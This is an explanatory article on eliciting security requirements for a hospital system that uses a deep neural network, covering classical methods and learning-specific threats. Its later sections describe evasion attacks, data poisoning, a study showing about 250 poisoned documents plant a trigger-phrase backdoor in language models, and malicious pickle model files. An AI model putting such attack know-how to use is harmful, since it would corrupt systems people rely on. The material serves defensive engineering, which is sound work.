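# Security requirements for deep neural networks: identifying the classical and the learning-specific ones

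## What a security requirement is and what a learned component changes

A security requirement is a checkable constraint on a system that protects something of value against a stated attacker. Engineers try to settle these constraints before they design the system. This is part of requirements engineering, the work of finding out (called elicitation), writing down, checking and maintaining what a system must achieve. If one component is a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, engineers have two kinds of security requirement to look for. Classical requirements, such as a rule about who may change a file, would apply even if no part of the system had learned anything. Learning-specific requirements, such as a rule that the network must withstand inputs an attacker has crafted to fool it, exist because the network's behaviour came from data.

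Requirements that nobody looks for tend to go unmet. *Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor that exposed some 40 million credit cards by keeping old transaction records where hackers could reach them. The company's security planning did not cover these records, even though they had become part of its system.

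*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) describes a hospital system with a learned component. Sensors measure patients' blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, and a phone app relays the readings to a central server at the hospital. The server queries a learned model, and medical staff use the predictions when deciding on treatment.

### From asset to control

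The readings are an asset, which Haley and colleagues define as any resource, tangible or not, that has value to the organisation. An analyst identifies threats to an asset by asking what harm could come to it from an action that violates confidentiality (only the right people see it), integrity (nobody has improperly changed it), availability (it is there when people need it) or accountability (somebody can trace who did what). Each threat is a triple of action, asset and harm. At the hospital, for example, someone could alter (action) the patient's readings (asset), and the doctor could then prescribe the wrong insulin dose (harm). Security engineers call that action tampering.

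A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker carry out a threat. Suppose the link between the phone app and the server is unauthenticated, meaning the server cannot check who sent a message. Anyone who can reach the server can then send it readings in a patient's name. The threat existed as soon as the readings had value, but the vulnerability depends on how the link is built. An analyst can therefore list threats before the system is designed, but can only guess at most of the vulnerabilities.

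The security goal is to prevent the threat, which here means preserving the integrity of the readings. That is too vague to build from, so Haley and colleagues define a security requirement as a constraint on one of the system's functions, precise enough to hand to a designer. The function here is "the server adds incoming readings to the patient's record", and the constraint is "the server shall reject readings from unregistered devices". A tester can get a yes-or-no answer by sending a reading from an unregistered device and checking whether it appears in the record. A statement that something bad must never happen cannot be tested this way, because the tester would have to show that no counterexample exists anywhere.

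A control is the mechanism that meets the requirement, and digital signatures would work here. Each registered device holds a secret key and uses it to compute a short code from every reading. The server uses the corresponding public key to confirm that the code matches both the reading and the device. Signatures also add new assets to the system, the secret keys and the register of devices, so the analyst has to repeat the analysis for those.

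The requirement does not quite achieve the goal, because an attacker on the patient's home network could alter the registered device's readings on their way to the server without tampering with the device. The goal also requires that the server shall reject any reading that differs from what the device sent. (Signatures happen to meet both requirements.) Whether this attacker belongs in the analysis depends on the attacker model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. Haley and colleagues hold that analysts can generally assess harm without reference to particular attackers, because an attacker's gain and an owner's loss need not match. Their example is Robert Morris, who released the Internet Worm apparently as an experiment and caused millions of dollars of damage. That seems right about harm, but analysts cannot judge whether a set of requirements is sufficient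 without specifying what the attacker can do.

### Why "use encryption" is not a requirement

"Use encryption" is a control worded as a requirement. It doesn't specify an asset or a harm, so a team could comply by encrypting the wrong thing. Encryption would also be a poor choice for the hospital's integrity goal. It hides a reading from eavesdroppers, but many ciphers, on their own, let an attacker change the encrypted message without anyone noticing.

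Engineers have long mistaken security mechanisms for security requirements. Firesmith (2003), in *Engineering Security Requirements*, blamed poor training and observed that engineers who make this mistake end up writing design constraints. The textbook chapter *Requirements Engineering for Secure Software* makes the same complaint about the usual lists of passwords, firewalls and virus scanners. These are ways to meet requirements that nobody has stated, such as authenticated access, and the requirements particular to the system get overlooked. Haley and colleagues give the example of an executive who works on a confidential spreadsheet. A lock on the office door might protect it, as might authentication and encryption in the program, but neither helps if the program reads the figures aloud and the office has thin walls.

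Official usage distinguishes security requirements from controls less strictly. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *security control* as a safeguard that serves "to meet a set of defined security requirements", which keeps the two separate. But one of its definitions of "security requirement" extends to the characteristics of a mechanism, so the term can also cover controls.

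Practitioners also disagree about what counts as a security requirement. In *How do practitioners reason about security requirements?*, Provenzano and Jongeling interviewed eight security experts from eight companies in late 2023 and showed each expert ten statements. One statement required customers to register with a unique username and password. Seven experts called it "absolutely" a security requirement and the eighth "mostly not", although a password is a mechanism. For "the system shall register real persons as customers", the answers ranged from "not at all" to "absolutely".

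So the separation between requirements and controls is a convention, and a document that ignores it is not necessarily wrong. It is useful for learned components because their controls are unreliable. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) concluded in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that an adaptive attacker might get round any single published AI-specific defence. A requirement that prescribes one particular defence becomes worthless once somebody breaks it, but one that states what the system must withstand still applies, and the engineers know that they no longer meet it.

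### What has to be true of the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on formal methods for requirements, described what it takes to satisfy any requirement. They start from the idea that requirements concern the world, not the machine. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates this with a lift. Passengers want the car to stop at their floor, but the control computer can only switch a motor and read sensors. Facts about the equipment connect what the computer does to where the car stops. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor.

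Three statements are in play. The requirement R is what the customer wants to be true in the world. The assumptions W (Jackson writes E, for environment) are what is true of the world whatever the machine does. The specification S is what the machine does at its boundary with the world. The developers have what they need when

W, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that R follows by proof from W and S. Jackson is careful to distinguish this from the plain implication "if W and S, then R". The implication would be one more claim about the world, which somebody would have to go and check, whereas the proof needs no knowledge beyond what W and S already contain. Zave counts it among the merits of the framework that it settles exactly when requirements engineering is finished.

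For the hospital the three statements might read:

- **R:** every reading in a patient's record came unaltered from a registered device.
- **S:** the server adds a reading to the record only if its signature checks out against a public key on the register.
- **W:** a registered device's secret key never leaves the device, and the device signs only readings that it took; nobody without the key can produce a signature that checks out; only authorised staff can add keys to the register.

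The server receives only messages, so S is about signatures while R is about devices, and meeting R depends heavily on W. In the lift example, W covers physics and maintenance, but in security, attackers try to make W false. If an attacker extracts the key from one stolen sensor, R fails even though the server still meets S.

Haley and colleagues call the unproved parts of W trust assumptions. They argue that every security argument makes at least one, namely that whatever the analyst left out will do no harm. Most analysts leave out the compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. Ken Thompson showed in his 1983 Turing Award lecture that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it produces.

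Writing the argument out can reveal a gap early. Haley and colleagues try to prove, for a small personnel system, that only human-resources staff receive personnel data. The proof fails because the design gives the system no way to identify those staff. The designers could post a guard at the door, add a credential check, or assume that all users are human-resources staff, an option the paper calls "dubious at best". They add the check, which relies on a new assumption that anyone with valid credentials is an authorised member of staff. That assumption may also be rebutted, for example because an employee could be dishonest.

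### How people make and use a deep neural network

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. The input, here a patient's recent readings as a list of numbers, passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. The last layer gives the prediction, perhaps the probability that the patient will deteriorate within a day. A large network has millions or billions of weights, too many to set by hand.

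A training algorithm sets them. Typically it starts from random weights, runs examples with known answers through the network, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Write f(x; θ) for the prediction that the weights θ give for an input x, and ℓ for the measure of error. Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, training looks for weights that make the average error small:

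(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Berghoff and colleagues, who work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describe the developer's role in training a neural network. The developer chooses the required performance, an untrained network, the data and the algorithm, then alternates between training and validation. If performance stalls, the developer starts again from new random weights or changes the conditions. Finally, the developer checks the network on a test set, which must be independent of the training data.

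*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a nine-stage process, taken from a study of Microsoft projects, in which evaluation and monitoring can lead back to earlier stages. Jaal and Bahsi lay out similar stages for the hospital, each of which creates assets.

| Stage | What happens in the hospital | Assets that the stage creates |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The central server supplies raw readings and medical records | Raw patient data; records of where they came from |
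| Labelling | Staff or scripts clean the data and attach the right answer to each example | Labels; training set; test set |
| Training | The algorithm fits the weights | Weights; training code |
| Tuning | A team adjusts settings that training leaves alone and prepares the model for use | Final model; its settings (hyperparameters) |
| Storage | A model registry keeps the models and their versions | Model files; version history |
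| Inference | The server submits a patient's readings and receives a prediction | Queries; predictions |
| Monitoring | A process regularly checks accuracy against reference examples | Reference data; performance figures |

Jaal and Bahsi assume that the hospital does all of this itself. A hospital that bought a finished model, or queried one at a cloud provider, would hold fewer of these assets and have to trust suppliers with the rest. Even in-house teams often start from someone else's data set, software framework or pre-trained network. Cryptography can show that a data set arrived unchanged, but not that the data were right to begin with. Berghoff and colleagues cite rates of wrong labels as high as 30 per cent with no attacker involved.

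The assets also depend on one another more than ordinary files usually do. Someone who changes the training labels changes the trained weights, and with them the predictions, without touching the model file, so strict permissions on the registry would not prevent it.

### Behaviour without a written specification

Programmers write ordinary code to a specification. For example, someone decides that the system shall raise an alarm when a patient's heart rate stays above 130 for five minutes, a programmer implements that rule, and a reviewer can check the code against it. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from examples. Nobody has written down which combinations of readings amount to deterioration, and if anyone could, the hospital would have little need for a network. When the network gives a surprising answer, there may be no document that determines whether the answer is a fault.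 Inspecting the weights doesn't solve this problem because, as Berghoff and colleagues note, people usually cannot work out the reasons for a network's predictions even when it performs well. Plenty of ordinary software also lacks a written specification, but an engineer can usually reconstruct one from the code.

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, expresses the difference formally by treating the behaviour of a system with learned parts as a function of its whole configuration: code, data, feature definitions, weights, any prompts, and the runtime environment. Alenezi calls such systems probabilistic, which could mislead because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. Such a system instead lacks a statement of what the output should be.

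Developers use measurement instead. In Alenezi's scheme, a specification consists of an evaluation data set, a list of measures and a threshold for each, and a configuration is acceptable if it meets every threshold on that data. The hospital might require the model to catch at least 95 per cent of the deteriorations in 5,000 patient histories that the developers kept out of training. Any check works from a finite sample, so it may accept an unacceptable configuration. A check that is sound at level δ does so with probability at most δ.

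When that threshold takes the place of S, W has to include the claim that future inputs will resemble the examples, because the requirement R concerns future patients. According to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), almost all machine learning algorithms rely on the assumption that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data. A new brand of sensor or a change in the patient population can make this assumption false by accident, and an attacker can make it false on purpose by choosing inputs instead of drawing them at random. A model that is wrong about one input in a thousand can pass the hospital's threshold, but an attacker who finds an input it gets wrong can send that input every time.

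## Classical security requirements and how they carry over to a neural network

Much of what the hospital has to protect is files, accounts and network connections. Four methods for finding the security requirements of such things appeared between 1999 and 2008, well before deep learning became common. An analyst can apply them to the hospital almost unchanged, because none depends on whether a component's behaviour was programmed or learned.

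### SQUARE

SQUARE, short for Security Quality Requirements Engineering, is a nine-step procedure from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Requirements engineers carry it out together with the stakeholders, the people who own, use or depend on the system. Mead, Hough and Stehney (2005), in *Security Quality Requirements Engineering (SQUARE) Methodology*, set out these steps:

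1. Agree on definitions. One stakeholder may take "access controls" to mean a policy on who may see what, and another the software that enforces it.
2. Identify security goals. The stakeholders state the system's business goal in one sentence, then rank about half a dozen security goals that support it.
3. Develop artifacts, such as architecture diagrams, accounts of normal use and misuse, and attack trees, which break an attacker's aim down into ways of achieving it.
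4. Assess the risks, giving each threat a likelihood and a consequence.
5. Choose an elicitation technique, such as interviews or a workshop, that suits the people and the project.
6. Elicit the requirements.
7. Categorise them, for example as essential or non-essential.
8. Prioritise them, since few clients can afford them all.
9. Inspect them for ambiguity, inconsistency and mistaken assumptions, and check that each one serves a goal.

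Mead and colleagues warn of two mistakes in step 6. The first is writing a requirement that nobody can verify, such as a demand that the system improve the availability of a customer service centre. A requirement to handle at least 300 simultaneous connections would be better. The second is prescribing a mechanism, which engineers have another chance to notice in step 7 because one of its categories is "architectural constraint".

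In 2004, students tried an earlier version of the method on a working asset-management system at a company given the alias Acme. Mead and Stehney, in an earlier paper also called *Security Quality Requirements Engineering (SQUARE) Methodology*, report that the first team ran out of time and delivered recommendations on architecture and policy instead of requirements. A second team then drew nine requirements from those recommendations and matched them to three security goals. The team therefore derived requirements from solutions, which reverses the proper order. One requirement is for "strong authentication measures" at every entrance to the system, but a tester could not tell whether a given measure was strong enough. Only three stakeholders took part, all from Acme's development team.

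The students learned more from the risk assessment, which found that insiders posed the most important risk and that an insider or a passer-by could easily defeat authentication. The assessment came seventh in that version, after elicitation, but Mead and colleagues put it fourth so that its results can guide elicitation. At the hospital, the stakeholders would have to include the people who label data and run the model registry, because they know about assets that doctors never see.

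### Misuse cases and abuse cases

Misuse cases are among the artifacts in step 3. Developers often describe a system's functions through use cases, which are short accounts of how someone does something useful with the system, such as a nurse looking up a prediction. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl define a misuse case as a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or a stakeholder.

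They advise analysts to write the ordinary use cases first, because a system can't be misused unless it has something to use. Analysts then add the likely misusers and what they would do, and look for the ordinary functions that each misuse relies on. The table applies a shortened form of their template to the hospital.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Replace the approved model |
| Misuser profile | A contractor who helps to run the model registry and has a working account |
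| Basic path | The contractor logs on, uploads an altered model and marks it as the current version. The server fetches it at the next restart and begins to use it |
| Ordinary functions used | Log on; upload a model; release a model |
| Precondition | The registry lets the same account upload a model and release it |
| Assumption | Nobody compares the model in use with the one that the clinical team tested |
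| Worst-case threat | Staff act on false predictions for months without discovering the cause |
| Wanted prevention guarantee | The server never uses a model that the clinical team has not approved |
| Wanted detection guarantee | The hospital learns of any unapproved change of model within an hour |
| Stakeholders and threats | Patients receive the wrong treatment; the hospital loses their trust |

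The misuse fails if its precondition or its assumption is false, so both suggest requirements. For example, the registry shall refuse to release a model on the authority of the account that uploaded it. The guarantees describe the outcome the hospital wants, and Sindre and Opdahl leave the means of achieving it to the design stage. They also point out that a convenient function may enable a dangerous misuse, and that the function's real cost then includes the cost of defending against it. If the contractor uploads models from home only to save a journey, the hospital might do better to drop remote uploading.

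McDermott and Fox's earlier paper, *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, proposed a similar technique, the abuse case, which describes the attacker's resources, skills and objectives in more detail. For an online teaching laboratory, they defined a "Script Kiddie", who works alone with other people's tools for about 24 hours, and a "Nazgul", who has an organisation's budget and up to 90 days. Designers can then argue that a defence is good enough against one attacker but not the other. Such arguments can quickly become outdated. McDermott and Fox suggested that 40-bit encryption keys would stop the Script Kiddie, but an ordinary computer can now search that many keys.

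An abuse case also covers a range of privileges, from the minimum needed to do the harm to the maximum the designers intend to deal with. The hospital's contractor needs only a registry account. Someone with administrator rights on the prediction server could replace the model there without touching the registry, and the rule about uploading and releasing would not prevent this.

Both techniques depend on what the analyst thinks of. Acme's students tried to reduce that dependence by matching their 22 misuse cases against separately drawn attack trees, and suggested that two teams might work in parallel. McDermott and Fox accept that abuse cases are incomplete, and value them because users and customers can understand them.

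### Anti-goals

An analyst can also derive attacks from the security goals themselves. This is the approach of van Lamsweerde, in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*. The analyst writes each goal precisely and negates it to get an anti-goal, something an attacker might want. For patients' records, the confidentiality goal for any person p and record r is

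¬Authorised(p, r) ⇒ ¬Knows(p, r)

It means that at no time does anyone without authorisation for a record know what is in it. The negation is

◊ ∃ p, r: ¬Authorised(p, r) ∧ Knows(p, r)

or, in words, at some time there is a person who knows a record without authorisation. Van Lamsweerde's method then continues in five further steps. The analyst asks who would benefit from the anti-goal, and why they would want it, which leads to more general anti-goals. Next the analyst asks how the attacker could achieve each one, and keeps dividing until every branch ends in either an anti-requirement, something the attacker can do, or a vulnerability, a condition in the software under attack. The last two steps establish what the attacker can observe and control, and which operations the attack needs.

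Van Lamsweerde's main example is a banking website. A thief needs an account number and its matching PIN. The logic yields two attacks, because the thief can start with a known account number and try PINs, or start with a known PIN and try account numbers. The usual limit of three PIN attempts blocks only the first attack. Researchers had already reported the second in a security test of a real bank.

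Suppose a criminal group wants the hospital's records, and the answer to "why?" is money. The analysis began with confidentiality, but asking how else the group could get money from the hospital adds a branch about availability. In the tree below, the attacker needs only one branch to succeed, but each branch requires both its anti-requirement (A) and its vulnerability (V).

- The group extorts money from the hospital.
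  - It threatens to publish patients' records, which it has taken from:
    - the training set. A: it takes over a data scientist's account. V: that account can export every record.
    - the prediction logs. A: it breaks into a support contractor's computer. V: the logs there hold readings next to patients' names.
    - the prediction service. A: it submits one patient number after another. V: the service returns the readings for any number it receives.
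    - an old disk. A: it buys the disk second-hand. V: the disk still holds readable data.
  - It stops the hospital from making predictions. A: it encrypts the model registry. V: the registry holds the only copy of the model.

The branch through the prediction service resembles a flaw found with van Lamsweerde's method at an online music shop, where anyone could read an order by guessing its number.

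The analyst now chooses a countermeasure for each branch. Van Lamsweerde lists general kinds of countermeasure, including removing the vulnerability, hiding it from the attacker, reducing the harm and restoring the goal afterwards. To remove the vulnerability in the prediction service, the analyst requires the service to answer staff members only about patients in their own care. Keeping names out of the training set reduces the harm from a stolen copy, and a backup of the model that the group cannot reach lets the hospital recover.

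Every countermeasure can lead to new anti-goals, and van Lamsweerde left open when the cycle ends. He had tried the method on only four cases. The logic also works only from recorded facts. If nobody records that the logs contain readings, no branch will include the logs. Likewise, an analyst who didn't know that a model's answers can reveal something about its training records would omit that branch.

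### Satisfaction arguments

Haley and colleagues divide the work into four stages: identify the system's functions, identify the security goals, constrain the functions with security requirements, and argue that the system satisfies them. Some goals come from threats to assets, and others from management principles such as separation of duties, which prevents any one person from controlling a whole sensitive process.

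The argument in the last stage has two parts. The outer argument is a formal proof from premises about how the system behaves. For the misuse case above, it could be:

Loaded → Signed, Signed → Approved, Loaded ⊢ Approved

If the server has loaded only models with valid signatures, and only models that the clinical team approved have valid signatures, then the clinical team approved every model the server has loaded. Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing that a valid signature means approval.

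Informal inner arguments support such premises. Haley and colleagues adapt their form from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who separated a claim from its grounds, the warrant that connects the two, and possible rebuttals. Here the claim is that a valid signature means approval. The ground is that only the clinical team can use the signing key, and the warrant is that the team signs only what it has approved. One rebuttal is that a doctor might sign without looking at the test results. Another is that somebody might give the training software the key to save time, and the software would then sign every model it produces.

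An analyst can add a function to answer a rebuttal or leave it unanswered, in which case it becomes a trust assumption. In their personnel example, Haley and colleagues address the risk of a dishonest employee by logging every use of the department's credentials and alerting its director to any use from outside the department. The hospital could similarly log each signature and alert the clinical team. If no affordable measure prevents the harm, the stakeholders may settle for detecting it and recovering.

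Schmitt and Liggesmeyer argue in *Implications of the Operational Environmental on Software Security Requirements Engineering* that developers must write down their trust assumptions about people they will never meet and give them to the customer, because software cannot enforce them. In their example, the developers of a web application see no need to check inputs because they assume that only legitimate users can reach it and that these users enter nothing malicious. The customer could isolate the network or filter the inputs, but has no reason to do so without knowing of these assumptions. A hospital that bought its model would likewise need to know the supplier's trust assumptions.

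No premise in the outer argument describes how the learned model behaves. "Approved" describes a decision by the clinical team, so the proof would still hold for a model with a fault that the team's tests had missed.

### Elicitation by security objective

Many teams use a simpler method than these and ask people about one security objective at a time. Corallo, Grupp and colleagues (2026) did this in *The EVerest Dataset for Secure Software Engineering* for EVerest, open-source software that runs electric vehicle charging stations. The project had no documented security requirements. The researchers sent its developers a questionnaire with separate parts on confidentiality, integrity, availability and authentication, each with a standard definition, some prompts and an example.

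Seven people replied with a total of 67 requirements. Three of the seven were from Pionix, the company that started the project. The researchers removed requirements that were too general, irrelevant or copied from the examples, which left 57.

| Objective | Requirements kept |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 25 |
| Availability | 11 |
| Authentication | 10 |
| Integrity | 8 |
| Uncategorised | 5 |

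The rows add up to 59 because two requirements have more than one label. In interviews of about 90 minutes each, four developers then rewrote 30 of the requirements to name particular components. This produced 93 detailed statements, and a check confirmed that 84 of them were requirements. One of these forbids storing authentication tokens, which work like temporary passwords, in plain text in log files or persistent storage. The researchers found that EVerest's code violated it, and the maintainers fixed the fault.

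A short questionnaire and a few interviews can find requirements that matter. There was no earlier list to compare with, so we cannot tell how many requirements the respondents missed. Three times as many answers concerned confidentiality as integrity, but this may reflect what comes to mind under each heading more than what charging stations need. The questionnaire also had no section on accountability, which STRIDE, a common list of six threat categories, covers under "repudiation". A hospital that reused the questionnaire could easily end up with no audit requirements.

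### The same requirements for a learned component

The rule about tokens would apply word for word to the hospital's prediction logs. An analyst can recognise other classical requirements that carry over by imagining that the hospital used a hand-written scoring program instead of a network. The hospital would still need to control who can replace the program and who can read the patients' data.

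Researchers have paid less attention to the security of the system surrounding a model than to attacks on the model or its data. In *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, Chen and Babar (2022) collected 52 papers on threats to such systems. Thirty concerned attacks on models, 15 concerned attacks on data, and seven concerned attacks on the surrounding system. Chen and Babar argue that security problems can come from ordinary defects in a system as well as from attacks on its learning.

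The table gives classical requirements for seven of the hospital's assets. The numbers are placeholders that the hospital would set for itself.

| Asset | Classical requirements | What changes in scale or form |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Access control: only the data team's accounts shall be able to read training records. Disposal: the hospital shall erase every copy of a record within 30 days of its expiry date. | One store holds many patients' histories, and preparing the data creates further copies. |
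| Labels | Audit: the labelling tool shall record who set or changed each label, and when. | A malicious edit can look exactly like a routine correction. |
| Weights | Access control: only the registry and the prediction server shall be able to read the weights. Integrity: the server shall refuse any file that differs from the approved one. | One file embodies the whole investment, and it may hold executable code. |
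| Model registry | Access control: nobody shall be able to release a model that they uploaded. Availability: staff shall be able to restore the last approved model within an hour. | Retraining may not reproduce a lost model. |
| Training pipeline | Supply-chain provenance: the pipeline shall use only libraries, data sets and pre-trained models whose source and version appear on an approved list. | Nobody can review pre-trained weights as they would review source code. |
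| Inference interface | Authenticity: the interface shall answer only requests that provably come from the hospital's server. Availability: it shall answer 200 requests a minute, each within two seconds. | A large network needs far more computation per request than a typical database lookup, so fewer requests can overload it. |
| Logs | Audit: the log shall record the time, input and model version for every prediction. Confidentiality: it shall contain no passwords or tokens in plain text. | A log detailed enough to reproduce a prediction contains medical data. |

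Confidentiality requirements change most for the weights. A network with ten million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes and fits on a memory stick. That file contains the result of the data collection, labelling, computing time and failed attempts that went into the model. A thief who also knows how the layers fit together can use it at once. Valuable programs can leak as single files too, so the difference is one of degree, but it justifies stricter limits on who can read the file. Encrypting the stored file gives only partial protection, because the server must decrypt the weights to use them.

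A file of model weights can contain executable instructions as well as numbers. Developers have often saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object. An attacker can add commands that run as soon as somebody loads the file, so a data scientist who opens a downloaded model just to look at it may give the attacker control of the computer. The hospital needs a requirement that loading a model shall not execute code from the file. A tester can check this with a file that contains a harmless command. One way to comply is to use a format such as safetensors, which stores only the numbers and a description of them.

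Provenance matters more for a pre-trained model than for a software library. Engineers can, at least in principle, read a library's source code and build the program themselves. To assess pre-trained weights, they have little information beyond who trained the model, on what data and by what process. Chen and Babar add that shared libraries and pre-trained models let attacks spread easily between systems.

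Backups also matter more for a neural network. Developers can normally rebuild a lost program from its source code, but if they lose a network's weights and train again from a new random start, they will probably get a different network, and the clinical team will have to test it again.

Disposal is harder to complete. The hospital must find the raw record, the cleaned version, the copies in the training and test sets, the backups and anything an outside labelling firm kept. Even after all of these are erased, the weights that the record helped to set remain in use, and a requirement to erase every copy does not specify whether the weights count as a copy.

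At the inference interface, the classical requirements govern who may send a request and how many requests the service must handle, but not which readings a request contains. A patient who runs upstairs before using the heart-rate sensor sends a genuine reading from a registered device, and the classical requirements give no grounds for refusing it.

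## Security requirements that exist only because behaviour is learned

A requirement that covers genuine but misleading readings has to constrain what the network does. It can rarely be absolute, unlike a requirement that the server reject every model file with an invalid signature. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) points out that the widely used learning algorithms have no proof of security, so nobody can promise that a network will withstand every misleading input. A learning-specific requirement therefore contains quantities, such as how large a change the network must tolerate or how many queries an attacker may send.

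*Adversarial Machine Learning* is NIST's taxonomy of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learned systems. It excludes attacks on the surrounding platform, which traditional cybersecurity taxonomies cover. NIST (2026) released a draft successor in November that focuses on agents, systems in which a model chooses actions and software carries them out. The table uses the 2025 edition's identifiers, which begin with "NISTAML".

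| Threat | Identifier | What it harms | Least access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | .022, .025 | Integrity of predictions | Control of an input |
| Data poisoning | .012, .013, .024 | Integrity or availability of predictions | Influence over some training examples |
| Poisoned pre-trained models and backdoors | .051, .023 | Integrity of the model | Control of the model or its data before the hospital receives it |
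| Model extraction | .031 | Confidentiality of the model | Queries |
| Membership inference and model inversion | .033, .032 | Confidentiality of training data | Queries |
| Inputs that exhaust computation | .014 | Availability of the service | Queries |
| Prompt injection | .018, .015 | Confidentiality, integrity or availability | Queries, or control of a document that the model reads |

### Describing the attacker

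An attacker model has four parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge, access (where they can interact with the system) and capability (how much they can do there). Vassilev and colleagues treat access and capability together, but a requirement needs to specify each separately. Two people may use the same query interface when one can send ten queries a day and the other can send a million.

Suppose a patient tries to get a hospital bed sooner by appearing to deteriorate. The patient knows nothing about the network's weights, can access only their own sensors, and can shift each reading by up to 5 per cent, perhaps by walking about before a measurement. The hospital might require that such shifts cause a false alarm for no more than one stable patient in 100. The table changes one part of this attacker model at a time.

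| Part | New attacker | Effect on the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A relative wants a real deterioration to go unnoticed | It must limit missed deteriorations, probably more strictly than false alarms |
| Knowledge | The patient has a copy of the weights | It must hold for the worst possible shift within 5 per cent, because the patient can now calculate it |
| Access | The patient's readings also enter the next training set | The hospital needs a further requirement about poisoned data |
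| Capability | The patient can shift readings by 40 per cent | The altered readings may match those of someone who is really ill, so no model could meet the requirement. A nurse would have to repeat the measurement |

Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the model, "black-box" if they know little or nothing, and "gray-box" if they know some of it, such as the arrangement of the layers but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge. Developers assume it to find out how a system fares in the worst case, which is also prudent because secrecy may not last. A contractor can leak the weights, and an attacker can sometimes build a good enough substitute for the model.

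### Inputs that fool the network

Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the right answer, including patterns that mean nothing to a person. An attacker can therefore disturb those patterns while changing almost nothing a person would notice.

In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to alter inputs so that a neural network makes errors. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. An attacker who has the weights can instead hold them fixed, calculate how the error would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and alter the input in the direction that increases the error most.

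Attackers without the weights can use the model's answers to estimate how to change an input so that it fools the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some work even if the model returns only a label without a confidence score. Attackers can also train a substitute model, find an input that fools it, and try that input on the target. This often works because different networks learn similar boundaries between their categories.

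Real attackers may evade a model without making tiny numerical changes to its input. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, which passed pages it was uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers identified 100 that attackers had adapted to evade the detector, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A requirement that covered only tiny numerical changes would not cover these methods.

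The rest of the system also affects whether an attack succeeds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign in memory after detecting it once, so an attacker has to hide it for longer. This is a reason to apply the requirement to the alert that staff receive, which may depend on several predictions.

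In general form, with the blanks in italics, the requirement is:

> If [party] changes [inputs] by no more than [amount], the system shall still give [output] in at least [percentage] of cases.

For the hospital, the requirement could be: if a patient or carer shifts each reading in a day's series by no more than 5 per cent, the system shall still raise an alert for at least 90 per cent of deteriorating patients. The numbers are again placeholders.

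The hospital should limit the phrase "shifts each reading" to changes that a body and a sensor can produce, or it may pay for protection against readings that cannot occur. An attacker can change almost any pixel in a digital image independently, but a patient who exercises changes heart rate and blood oxygen together. Researchers who attacked detectors of malicious network traffic found that methods designed for images often produced traffic that could not exist.

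It must also keep its ordinary accuracy requirements, because a model that raised an alert for everyone would meet the requirement above. The usual defence, adversarial training, also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In adversarial training, developers add misleading inputs with their correct answers to the training data.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model misbehaves. Anyone who supplies training data helps determine the system's behaviour, even without authority over it. At the hospital, this includes the staff who attach labels and, if the data team retrains the network on patients' readings, the patients.

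The simplest way to poison training data is to give examples the wrong labels. Attackers who cannot choose the labels can still submit misleading examples for somebody else to label correctly, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. Some attackers want to make the model useless for everyone. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an availability attack, though Berghoff and colleagues note that this differs somewhat from the term's usual meaning, because the service still runs but gives wrong answers on a large scale. Developers can usually detect such an attack because accuracy drops, but they are much less likely to notice one that affects only a few chosen cases.

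Most documented cases of data poisoning involved systems that kept learning after release. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after less than 24 hours because users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. A hospital that trains its network once, on old records, gives attackers fewer opportunities than one that retrains every month.

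It would be natural to state the requirement in terms of the share of data that an attacker controls, but a percentage can be misleading. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, even though the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up roughly 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The planted behaviour was crude, since a particular phrase made the models produce gibberish, and a small network trained on medical readings may respond differently. But the result is a good reason to specify a number of examples as well as a share:

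> If [party] adds or changes up to [number] training examples, with [level of control over the labels], the trained model shall still meet [performance threshold] overall and for [specified groups].

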